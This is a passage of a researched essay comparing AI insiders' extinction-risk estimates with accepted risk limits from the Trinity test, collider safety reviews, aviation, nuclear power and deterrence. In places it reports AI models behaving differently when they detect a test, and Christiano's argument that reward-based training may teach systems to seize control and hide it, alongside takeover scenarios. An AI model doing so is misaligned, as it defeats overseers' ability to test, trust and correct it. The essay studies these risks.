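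Kent agrees that the number has no scientific basis, since LA-602 provides no way to derive a probability. But Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. This is weak evidence, since the article caused no controversy and Compton had little reason to respond. The article also reports Compton saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that remark rules out any such risk, including three in a million.

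For the debate about AI, the level of risk a responsible official would accept matters more than whether Compton calculated the risk correctly. If Buck's account is right, Compton thought three in a million was about as much as anyone should accept, even in the middle of a world war and with the fear that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, though.

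### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, the physicist who worked with Bostrom on planetary catastrophes, has proposed that AI companies follow Compton's example. In 2025 he and three students published a paper calling on developers to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent system. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark puts this probability at 90% if someone builds artificial superintelligence. If both numbers are taken at face value, his estimate is 300,000 times Compton's threshold, though losing control need not lead to extinction.

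The proposal borrows two useful practices from the Manhattan Project. The physicists studied the danger before the test, and Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped write the most detailed argument against it. If Buck's account is accurate, Compton also named a limit before seeing the result, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever number was calculated is acceptable. The policy of exaggerating the danger at every doubtful step is also worth copying, because it makes a favourable answer more convincing.

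Such a calculation would be much harder for AI. Teller had named a single mechanism, and physicists already understood the forces between nuclei and how hot electrons radiate. Where they lacked a measurement, they could substitute a value high enough to be safe. Nobody has an equation that relates how a model is trained to the chance that it will escape human control, so AI researchers have no equivalent quantities to overestimate. Tegmark asks companies for a percentage instead of a statement that they "feel good about it", but without such an equation the percentage would be closer to Hubinger's personal probability than to the ratio in LA-602.

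AI developers rely on tests instead. Häggström compares the end of LA-602 with the report OpenAI published with its model GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said that further research was needed. The wording is similar, but the evidence differs. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used physical arguments that covered every possible temperature. OpenAI had tried the model on a limited set of tasks, and as Häggström points out, no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use. A capable model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that physicists studying nitrogen do not face.

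A sound calculation that one bomb won't ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere also holds for every later bomb of similar size. With AI, each new model may bring a new danger. Häggström warns that if each release is allowed its own risk, the total therefore grows quickly. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, 35 releases would bring the total risk above 50%.

Wartime secrecy makes Compton's threshold a poor guide to what the public would accept. If Compton set one at all, he did so without asking anyone outside the project, and readers of *The American Weekly* learned of the danger only 14 years after it had passed. Their calm shows little about what they would have said in 1945. Some scientists saw the problem at the time. In early 1946, before a series of tests that included an underwater explosion, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for running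 even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. The explosion worried Bridgman less than the possibility that the public would turn against science altogether if people later discovered that scientists had risked the world on a flimsy argument.

### The Moon as evidence

The same difficulty came up in public in 1999, when Brookhaven was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. That summer the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The suggested disaster that received the most attention involved strangelets, tiny lumps of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet.

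Kent lists five conditions that must all hold for this to happen. Strange matter must be stable, some lumps of it must be negatively charged, the collider must be able to make these lumps, they must survive slowing down in ordinary matter, and they must then set off the runaway reaction. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing.

Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Wit Busza led one for Brookhaven, and the other consisted of Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, with de Rújula speaking for CERN. Both groups argued from theory but also looked for evidence that depended less on it. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, one should have destroyed the Moon by now.

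Their argument has the same form as the one from human survival. Let p be the chance that the collider makes a dangerous strangelet during its planned ten years of operation, and suppose the Moon has experienced k times as many equivalent collisions. The expected number of dangerous strangelets made on the Moon is then kp, and the probability that the Moon survives is

e^(−kp)

The value of k depends on assumptions about how strangelets form and behave. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so anything it makes flies off at high speed and may break up before it can do harm. Two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. In the revised Brookhaven review, k is about 50 billion under the most favourable assumptions and about 100,000 under the least favourable. The review sets its bounds at kp = 1, so the bounds on p are 2 in 100 billion in the first case and 1 in 100,000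 in the second. Dar, de Rújula and Heinz used the observed rate of exploding stars instead of the Moon, and their main bound was 2 in 100 million over the ten years.

Kent points out that kp = 1 is a lenient cutoff, because the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. To exclude a value of p with 95% confidence, kp must be about 3, which makes each bound from the Moon about three times weaker.

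Both groups had also misread their own results. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, one set of assumptions gave a bound of about 1 in 10,000, which Busza and colleagues said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects they were thinking about a collider that was almost certain to destroy the Earth. With k at 10,000 and p close to 1, the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against such a collider, but it doesn't rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, which is the kind of risk people were worried about.

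Dar, de Rújula and Heinz wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The bound was 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run, which adds up to one over 50 million such runs. It was therefore compatible with a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth within those 500 million years.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group removed its reassuring remarks and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. It also stressed that the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves. Kent doesn't dispute that, and says the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. His complaint is that, as he understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

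### From a probability to expected deaths

A chance of 2 in 100 million sounds negligible. It is about the same as a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But a strangelet would kill everyone at once, so Kent multiplies the probability by the population of the time:

0.00000002 × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths

The weakest bound derived from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. For expected deaths to be below one, the probability must be below about 1.6 in 10 billion.

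De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent's argument for doing so starts from the assumption that nobody would approve the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. It then adds two principles from standard risk analysis: a thousand deaths are at least a thousand times as bad as one, and a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average. People who buy insurance act on the second principle when they pay more in premiums than they expect to get back. Together the principles imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. This argument doesn't need a long series of colliders over which the deaths could average out at 120 each, so Hansson's point about unique events doesn't count against it.

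Someone could still reject the second principle where lives are concerned, and prefer the gamble to 120 certain deaths because it will almost certainly kill nobody. A one in a million chance that an AI model kills everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to strange conclusions, and decision theorists have not agreed on how to handle such cases. Häggström therefore gives the result serious weight without treating it as decisive. This doubt matters for colliders and for limits like Russell's, but much less for a 10% risk.

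Kent's second calculation asks what limit would be consistent with existing policy on radiation. British rules for the disposal of solid nuclear waste told operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. Kent takes a typical accident of this kind to kill about five people. If a one in a million yearly chance of killing five people is the most that policy allows, the equivalent chance of killing six billion is

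0.000001 × 5 / 6 billion ≈ 10^-15 a year

or about one in a million billion.

The third calculation also counts people not yet born. The Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years. If ten billion people are alive at any one time and each lives for 100 years, the total is 10^17 future lives, ten million times as many as are alive at once. The limit must then fall by the same factor, to 10^-22 a year. Kent supports this by citing the same British guidance, under which future people should have at least as much protection as people living now.

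That guidance concerns people who will exist and could suffer from buried waste, but after an extinction there would be no such people. The extra factor disappears on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss when future generations never exist, but the 10^-15 figure does not depend on the answer.

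The next table applies the first of these calculations to several benchmarks. It uses today's population of about eight billion, so its collider figures are higher than Kent's.

| Risk | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's estimate for AI | 10% over ten years | 800 million |
| Weakest bound from the Moon (Kent) | 1 in 100,000 over ten years | 80,000 |
| Compton's threshold (Kent) | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
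| The rival version of it (Horgan) | 1 in 3 million, once | about 2,700 |
| Bound from exploding stars (Kent) | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 160 |
| Russell's limit for AI | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
| Consistency with radiation policy (Kent) | 10^-15 a year | 1 every 125,000 years |

Russell's limit looks extremely strict compared with Hubinger's estimate, but it is ten million times looser than the limit Kent derives from radiation policy. A company that said its product would certainly kill 80 people a year might well get permission to sell it, as car makers do, but only if the benefits were large.

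### Benefits

One objection to these calculations, as to a ceiling based on natural risks, is that they ignore benefits. Kent answers that the figure of 120 deaths already takes benefits into account. Everyone involved knew what the collider might teach physicists, and Kent is confident that they would still have refused to run it if it were certain to kill 120 people. The objection is stronger against the limit of 10^-15. Basic research occasionally leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance that a collider does so, though small, may be far greater than 10^-15. Kent accepts that this could justify a looser limit, although research could also lead to unforeseen harm. Brookhaven, however, had defended the collider by telling the public that the risk was negligible, not by appealing to such benefits.

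Compton's threshold is easier to defend if the bomb's benefits are counted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed some 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. A bomb that shortened the war by a single day could have saved more than 7,000 lives, leaving aside the people it killed. The result reverses if future generations are also counted, because three in a million of Kent's 10^17 future lives is an expected loss of 300 billion lives.

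People also expect far larger benefits from AI than from a collider, so developers could reasonably accept more risk than Kent's limit allows. Kent's test still applies if the risk is restated as a number of certain deaths. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% and wants to go ahead has to believe that AI would be worth building even if it were certain to kill 800 million people. Bostrom compares AI with heart surgery to try to show that the benefits could be that large.

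### When the safety argument may be wrong

The evidence from the Moon was also no help in assessing a different disaster on the list, in which a collision makes empty space collapse into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Survivorship bias is therefore complete, because the Moon and the stars would look intact to every living observer however often such collapses happened.

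Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided this problem. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster arrived. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They compared this date with estimates of when habitable planets formed to derive their upper limit of one disaster per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. The Brookhaven review had found that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. The yearly risk from colliders is therefore below about 1 in a trillion.

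For six billion people, this bound allows about one expected death every 170 years. That comfortably meets Kent's first standard but is still 1,000 times too high to be consistent with radiation policy. Tegmark and Bostrom also state that their bound does not in general cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as those caused by engineered microbes. Superintelligent AI would also be a new technology, so the bound does not in general cover its risks either.

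A bound of 1 in a trillion also assumes that the reasoning behind it contains no mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using colliders as their main example. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of a disaster at some tiny value. The full probability of the disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

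The tiny value appears only in the first part. Suppose the argument puts the risk at 10^-12 a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the true risk is one in a million a year. The second part is then 10^-9, a thousand times larger than the argument's own figure. A lower chance of error would help, as would a separate reason to think the disaster is unlikely even if the argument fails, but a more precise calculation would not.

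One in 1,000 may be optimistic, since even the first Brookhaven review, written by distinguished physicists, contained a serious mistake about what its own bound meant. The Berkeley group was right about nitrogen in 1942, but Bethe told Horgan that they also thought then that it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, and that it turned out to be very difficult. In that case they happened to have overestimated the danger.

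A flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. If the lunar evidence had proved worthless, physicists would still have had theoretical reasons to doubt that strangelets exist. Several arguments together can support a much lower probability of disaster than any one of them alone, if they don't share the same mistake. Kent warns that the collider arguments were only partly independent, because the calculations about the Moon relied on some of the same theory.

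Under the formula, if an AI developer's safety argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, meeting Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year would require the yearly risk of extinction, given a flaw, to be below one in a million. The collider physicists could defend such a claim because most of their colleagues thought the disaster impossible even before anyone considered the evidence from the Moon. AI researchers have no such agreement. Some, including Hubinger and Tegmark, expect that a superintelligent system without adequate safeguards could well be catastrophic, so for them a flaw in the safety argument would leave most of the danger in place.

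Kent recommends setting the acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and having people with no stake in the experiment check whether it meets that level. Both steps are possible without a theory of how AI systems fail. They would prevent a laboratory that wants to go ahead from choosing the limit after seeing the estimate, though they would not produce a reliable probability.

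## AI insiders' estimates beside the limits of other industries

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants do roughly what Kent recommends. They set a limit on risk in advance, and manufacturers and operators must convince them that the risk will stay below it. No regulator has set such a limit for AI, but several people who build or study AI have published estimates of the chance of catastrophe. These estimates are far higher than the aircraft and nuclear limits, though how much higher depends on which event an estimate describes and what a limit covers.

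### What the insiders estimated

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is the most specific about the outcome, since it refers to the death of all humans. In the post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes, Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. GDN Online notes that the post did not explain how extinction would happen. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, gave no number and referred more broadly to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years.

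In 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%, and the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at up to 50% (Fortune, 2023). Neither figure came with a date. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026 and, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Christiano described these numbers as subjective beliefs, without a model behind them that could make them precise or stable.

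Two months later Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defined an "AI takeover" there as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but the definition does not require any deaths. Christiano said that if development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast published on 16 November, Patel asked about the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, answered "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

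Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The size of the change is less clear than the headline suggests. Measured as a ratio, September's 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%, so the November phrase could mean a sharp rise or almost none. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, applies the coin flip to the next year or so, whereas Wells gives three years. Wilkins also quotes Christiano giving "maybe 20 percent" for a much broader event within a year, in which AI stops people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering "collateral damage".

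Other well-known estimates are even less detailed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Axios gives no time span for either estimate.

Larger groups have given lower estimates. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI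 researchers in 2023 and asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, without setting a deadline. The median answer was 5%.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | above 10% | above 1.05% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% | 5.3% |
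| Christiano, November 2026, at full speed | AI takeover | 3 years | about 50% | about 21% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | nearer 10% than 1% | the same |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% | – |
| Hinton | Human extinction | none given | 10–20% | – |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | none given | 5% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | to 2100 | 3% | 0.039% |
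| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | to 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |

These estimates can't be meaningfully averaged because they cover different outcomes. Some are for a takeover, which may leave survivors, and others are for things going really badly, which may still leave humans in charge. The coin-flip estimate assumes that developers race, so it is consistent with a lower figure that allows for governments stepping in. Only Hubinger, Hinton and the tournament forecasters gave a number for extinction alone, and the two tournament groups answered before the advances of the past four years.

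### What aviation and nuclear limits cover

Ziosi and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for American aviation. This limit applies separately to each failure condition, meaning each way the aircraft's systems can fail, such as the loss of all flight controls. European certification guidance explains the reasoning. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system failures in ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per flight-hour.

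A p(doom) covers every route to disaster, so it should be compared with the limit for all of an aircraft's failure conditions combined, which is one in ten million per flight hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that comes to about 3 in 10,000 a year. Hubinger's 1.05% a year is 35 times higher. Using the limit for a single failure condition would give 3,500 times, overstating the ratio a hundredfold. These ratios don't account for the number of people at risk, and an airliner carries only a few hundred.

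British nuclear limits apply to the risk to a person instead of the risk from a machine. Ziosi and colleagues report that the regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, British practice requires the operator to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. This limit is easier to apply to AI because extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is also each person's probability of dying from it. Hubinger's figure is about a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 limit. The median superforecaster's is about 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit, so by this test a developer who agreed with that estimate would have to keep reducing the risk but could continue operating.

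That result is too generous to AI, because a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die together. The British regulator has a separate target for accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 people or more, with an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters' estimate is five times that. The target is also the same for a hundred deaths as for eight billion, since no nuclear accident could kill everyone.

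### Russell's step from meltdown to extinction

In the December 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell told the journalist Damian Whitworth that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be" between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Russell concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

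The step makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. It is hard to dispute that the limit for extinction should be stricter. How much stricter is a matter of judgement, and a factor of 10 to 100 is modest. For that factor to keep expected deaths equal under the two limits, a meltdown would have to kill between 80 million and 800 million people, and real meltdowns have killed far fewer. Russell's standard is therefore lenient compared with proportional scaling, which would make it thousands of times stricter, as Kent's calculation from nuclear waste did.

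Russell's starting point, an accepted meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million a year, is less secure. The New World reports him as saying that people accept a risk of one in a million, which by the same step would make the limit on extinction ten times looser. The actual meltdown rate has been much higher than either figure. Meltdowns have destroyed five large power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Newer designs should be safer. But if societies accept the risks they have lived with, the accepted risk is nearer to 1 in 4,000 a year than to 1 in 10 million, although not every society accepted it, as Germany shut all its reactors after Fukushima. Applying Russell's step to 1 in 4,000 gives an extinction limit between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 400,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate is still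 about 400 to 4,000 times higher than these limits.

Russell did not explain the multiple of 100,000 to a million. It matches a 10% risk spread over a century, or about 0.1% a year. A 10% risk spread over a decade would give a multiple of one million to ten million. The interview quotes estimates of 10% from Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, 20% from Musk and 25% from Amodei, but gives no time span for them, so they don't show which multiple is right.

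### Personal judgements and engineering data

Each of these multiples is an insider's guess divided by an engineering limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such guesses should not be used in policy. They accept that a 10% risk over a few decades would make the issue a top priority if there were grounds for believing it. But they say a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works here.

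One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Extinction by AI has no similar past events. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, which works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. But AI risk depends on technical progress and government action, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

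That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on the published graph. Participants argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet showing reliably that the other is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then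 happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to report a number from the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection also raises estimates, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that there is no historical data on loss of control, and that putting a number on a risk can create a false sense of precision. Christiano concedes much the same in his caveat about subjective beliefs. The incentives of the people who supply the numbers are also disputed. Critics told Axios that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour them. Coxon, by contrast, believes that senior people understate their fears in public.

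Engineering failure rates and Christiano's estimate are more alike than they look. Engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion flight-hours from the failure rates of individual components and the ways those failures combine. No one has measured such a rate by counting, because confirming it with 95% confidence would require an aircraft type to fly three billion hours without the failure. Christiano's estimate can also be broken into parts. On the podcast, Christiano put the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down at about one in three. According to Patel's summary, Christiano also thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Multiplying one third by one half gives about 17%, which fits the remark that the risk at full speed is significantly more than 10%.

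The two calculations differ because a laboratory can test a valve thousands of times, but nobody can test how often superintelligence escapes control. Breaking an estimate into parts helps critics see where they disagree. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away can reject the one-in-three figure and keep the rest. But each part is still a judgement, so their product should be compared with other judgements, and a precise ratio between it and an aviation limit is meaningless. If Hubinger's estimate is right, the risk is 35 times the allowance for a whole aircraft, but this comparison is not evidence that the estimate is right.

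A reader commenting on the Princeton essay raises another difficulty. One can state the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and the same companies work on making their products controllable. Christiano's figures, for example, depend on assumptions about what developers and governments will do. An aviation limit avoids this problem because it applies to a finished design.

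### Who has to prove what

Those who defend the comparison can drop the insiders' estimates and still apply other industries' limits to AI. A company that applied to open a nuclear plant but said nobody could estimate the chance of a meltdown would not get a licence. Russell would put the same burden of proof on AI developers. In the interview, he compared building superintelligence to putting the whole world on a plane that takes off and never lands, and said people should not board it "unless we are absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". He also asked governments, when speaking to NDTV, to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

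Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that whoever wants to restrict AI must justify the risk estimate behind the restriction, because a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would definitely hurt people who use those models but address only a speculative risk. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

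The essay weakens its case by also claiming that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader objected that people who think the risk can't be forecast have no basis for confidence in that claim either. When an activity endangers bystanders, the principle about freedom can be used to argue for restrictions as well as against them. For example, an airline's freedom to fly an untested aircraft has never outweighed the right to safety of the people on the ground.

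Russell's rule, which demands proof that the extinction risk is below 1 in 100 million, would stop harmless inventions along with dangerous ones, because any new technology lacks failure data. Regulators need some reason to suspect a catastrophe before they ask for proof that it won't happen. Insiders' estimates can supply that reason, but only if there are arguments behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with an imagined forecast of an 80% chance of an alien landing, which nobody would take seriously without evidence.

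Christiano argues in the statement that companies may soon automate AI research, after which better systems would build their successors even faster. Christiano also argues that training systems by rewarding results, as companies do now, may teach them to seize control and hide that they are doing so. The statement cites recent incidents as evidence of this second danger. A regulator could find these arguments strong enough to require a safety case and still think the 10% estimate is far too high. The regulator would then have to decide how low the developer's own estimate must be, and a limit from aviation or nuclear power would again be useful for that decision.

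Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration limits how often catastrophic failures may happen, whereas AI companies choose their own thresholds and often leave out any safety margin for errors in their tests. Some companies say they would stop a release if a threshold were crossed, while others say only that they would add safeguards.

### What insiders reveal by staying

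Some critics say insiders would quit if they believed their own estimates. Wilkins asks why researchers who expect AI to wipe out humanity are not "ripping the wires out of the walls", and finds it odd that such warnings come from someone on OpenAI's board. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke describes people who decided the fear must be fake because anyone who sincerely held it would be bombing data centres. Goedecke answers that many researchers do believe in the danger, and that such people have been writing about it since the mid-2000s. The belief can't have begun as marketing for OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company existed then.

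Even if AI insiders sincerely put the risk at 10%, their decision to stay in their jobs does not show that they find it tolerable, because quitting would not remove the risk. Suppose a safety researcher thinks the risk is 10% without their work and 9.9% with it. Staying is then the better choice even if they consider any risk above one in a billion intolerable. An engineer who makes the models more capable cannot claim to lower the risk, but may believe that quitting would not lower it either, because a replacement would do identical work.

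In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the safety researcher Christiano explains the decision by saying that the industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Christiano will sit on the board's safety committee, which has formal power to halt the release of a model. Commenters under the statement disagreed about how useful the role would be. One thought it defensible and trusted Christiano to resign publicly if it proved useless. Another objected that most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company, before any release. A third had left a shared online forum in protest, arguing that AI companies had captured the people who were supposed to restrain them.

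Chief executives have more influence than employees, but Russell describes them as trapped too. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says investors would fire a chief executive who held back the next system until someone had solved the control problem. He adds that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Their conduct shows that they prefer racing to dropping out alone, but not what they would choose if all could stop together. Saying they would stop commits them to little until someone offers a joint halt.

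Christiano came close to describing such an offer. Constantin reports that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect the results from thieves. According to Constantin, he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. Christiano admitted that few share this view. Acting together, the staff of these two leading companies could change the pace of the whole field, so their reluctance is better evidence that they tolerate the risk than any one person's decision to keep a job. But some may think the risk is much lower than Christiano does, or expect a Chinese competitor to catch up during the pause.

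AI insiders are poor representatives of everyone else in how much risk they tolerate. Many of them earn high salaries and own shares that rise in value as AI advances. Christiano holds no OpenAI shares, but he took a position with some power over the outcome. People outside the companies face the same chance of extinction without that pay or influence.

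## What living with nuclear weapons shows about accepted risk

Governments have exposed everyone to a catastrophic risk for much longer than AI companies have. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and at least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since. They keep them to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. If deterrence fails, millions or billions of people could die, and most estimates put the yearly chance of that far above the limit for any reactor or aircraft.

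Leaders have known this for decades and have kept the weapons. James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, expected the country to rely on deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Ordinary people also know about the danger. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which the share of American adults who thought nuclear war at least fairly likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. Americans still took out mortgages, had children and voted for parties that support the arsenal. Judged by these choices, people seem willing to live with a substantial yearly risk of catastrophe in return for security. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and end poverty could argue that its benefits justify at least as much risk.

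### Estimates of the chance of war

President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. His adviser McGeorge Bundy thought it was about one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Martin Hellman collects these estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* and describes dangers that none of the Americans knew about. US destroyers were dropping practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine whose captain, according to a crew member, ordered a nuclear torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of using it. Soviet troops in Cuba also had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel the invasion that American generals were recommending.

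Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, turned this history into a yearly rate with a method from reactor safety, which divides a disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains the calculation, which covers only wars that start with a crisis over Cuba:

- Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year.
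- One of the three did, which gives 2% a year.
- A crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon 10 to 50% of the time, which gives 0.2 to 1% a year.

The final step is from first use to full-scale war. Hellman's overall result is 0.02 to 0.5% a year, which implies a chance of 10 to 50% for this step too. The estimates for the first two steps are based on historical data, though only three events, and those for the last two are judgements. Hellman considers the result an underestimate because it leaves out every other possible cause of war.

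Hellman later settled on about 1% a year for all causes by ruling out the alternatives. A rate of 10% is hard to reconcile with 66 years of deterrence without a nuclear war. A rate of 0.1% would mean that deterrence typically lasts about 1,000 years, long enough for about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he doubts that the world would survive them all. The argument against 0.1% depends on the odds assigned to each crisis. The chance of getting through 15 would be about 0.2% using Kennedy's lower figure of one in three, but 86% using Bundy's one in 100.

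Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a war that starts by mistake, when American or Russian leaders believe a false alarm and launch their missiles. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of events when any one of them is enough. In calm times, a false alarm leads to war only if it looks convincing on more than one type of sensor, officers refer it to the president, and the president orders a launch within minutes. During a crisis, a single unexplained alarm might be enough.

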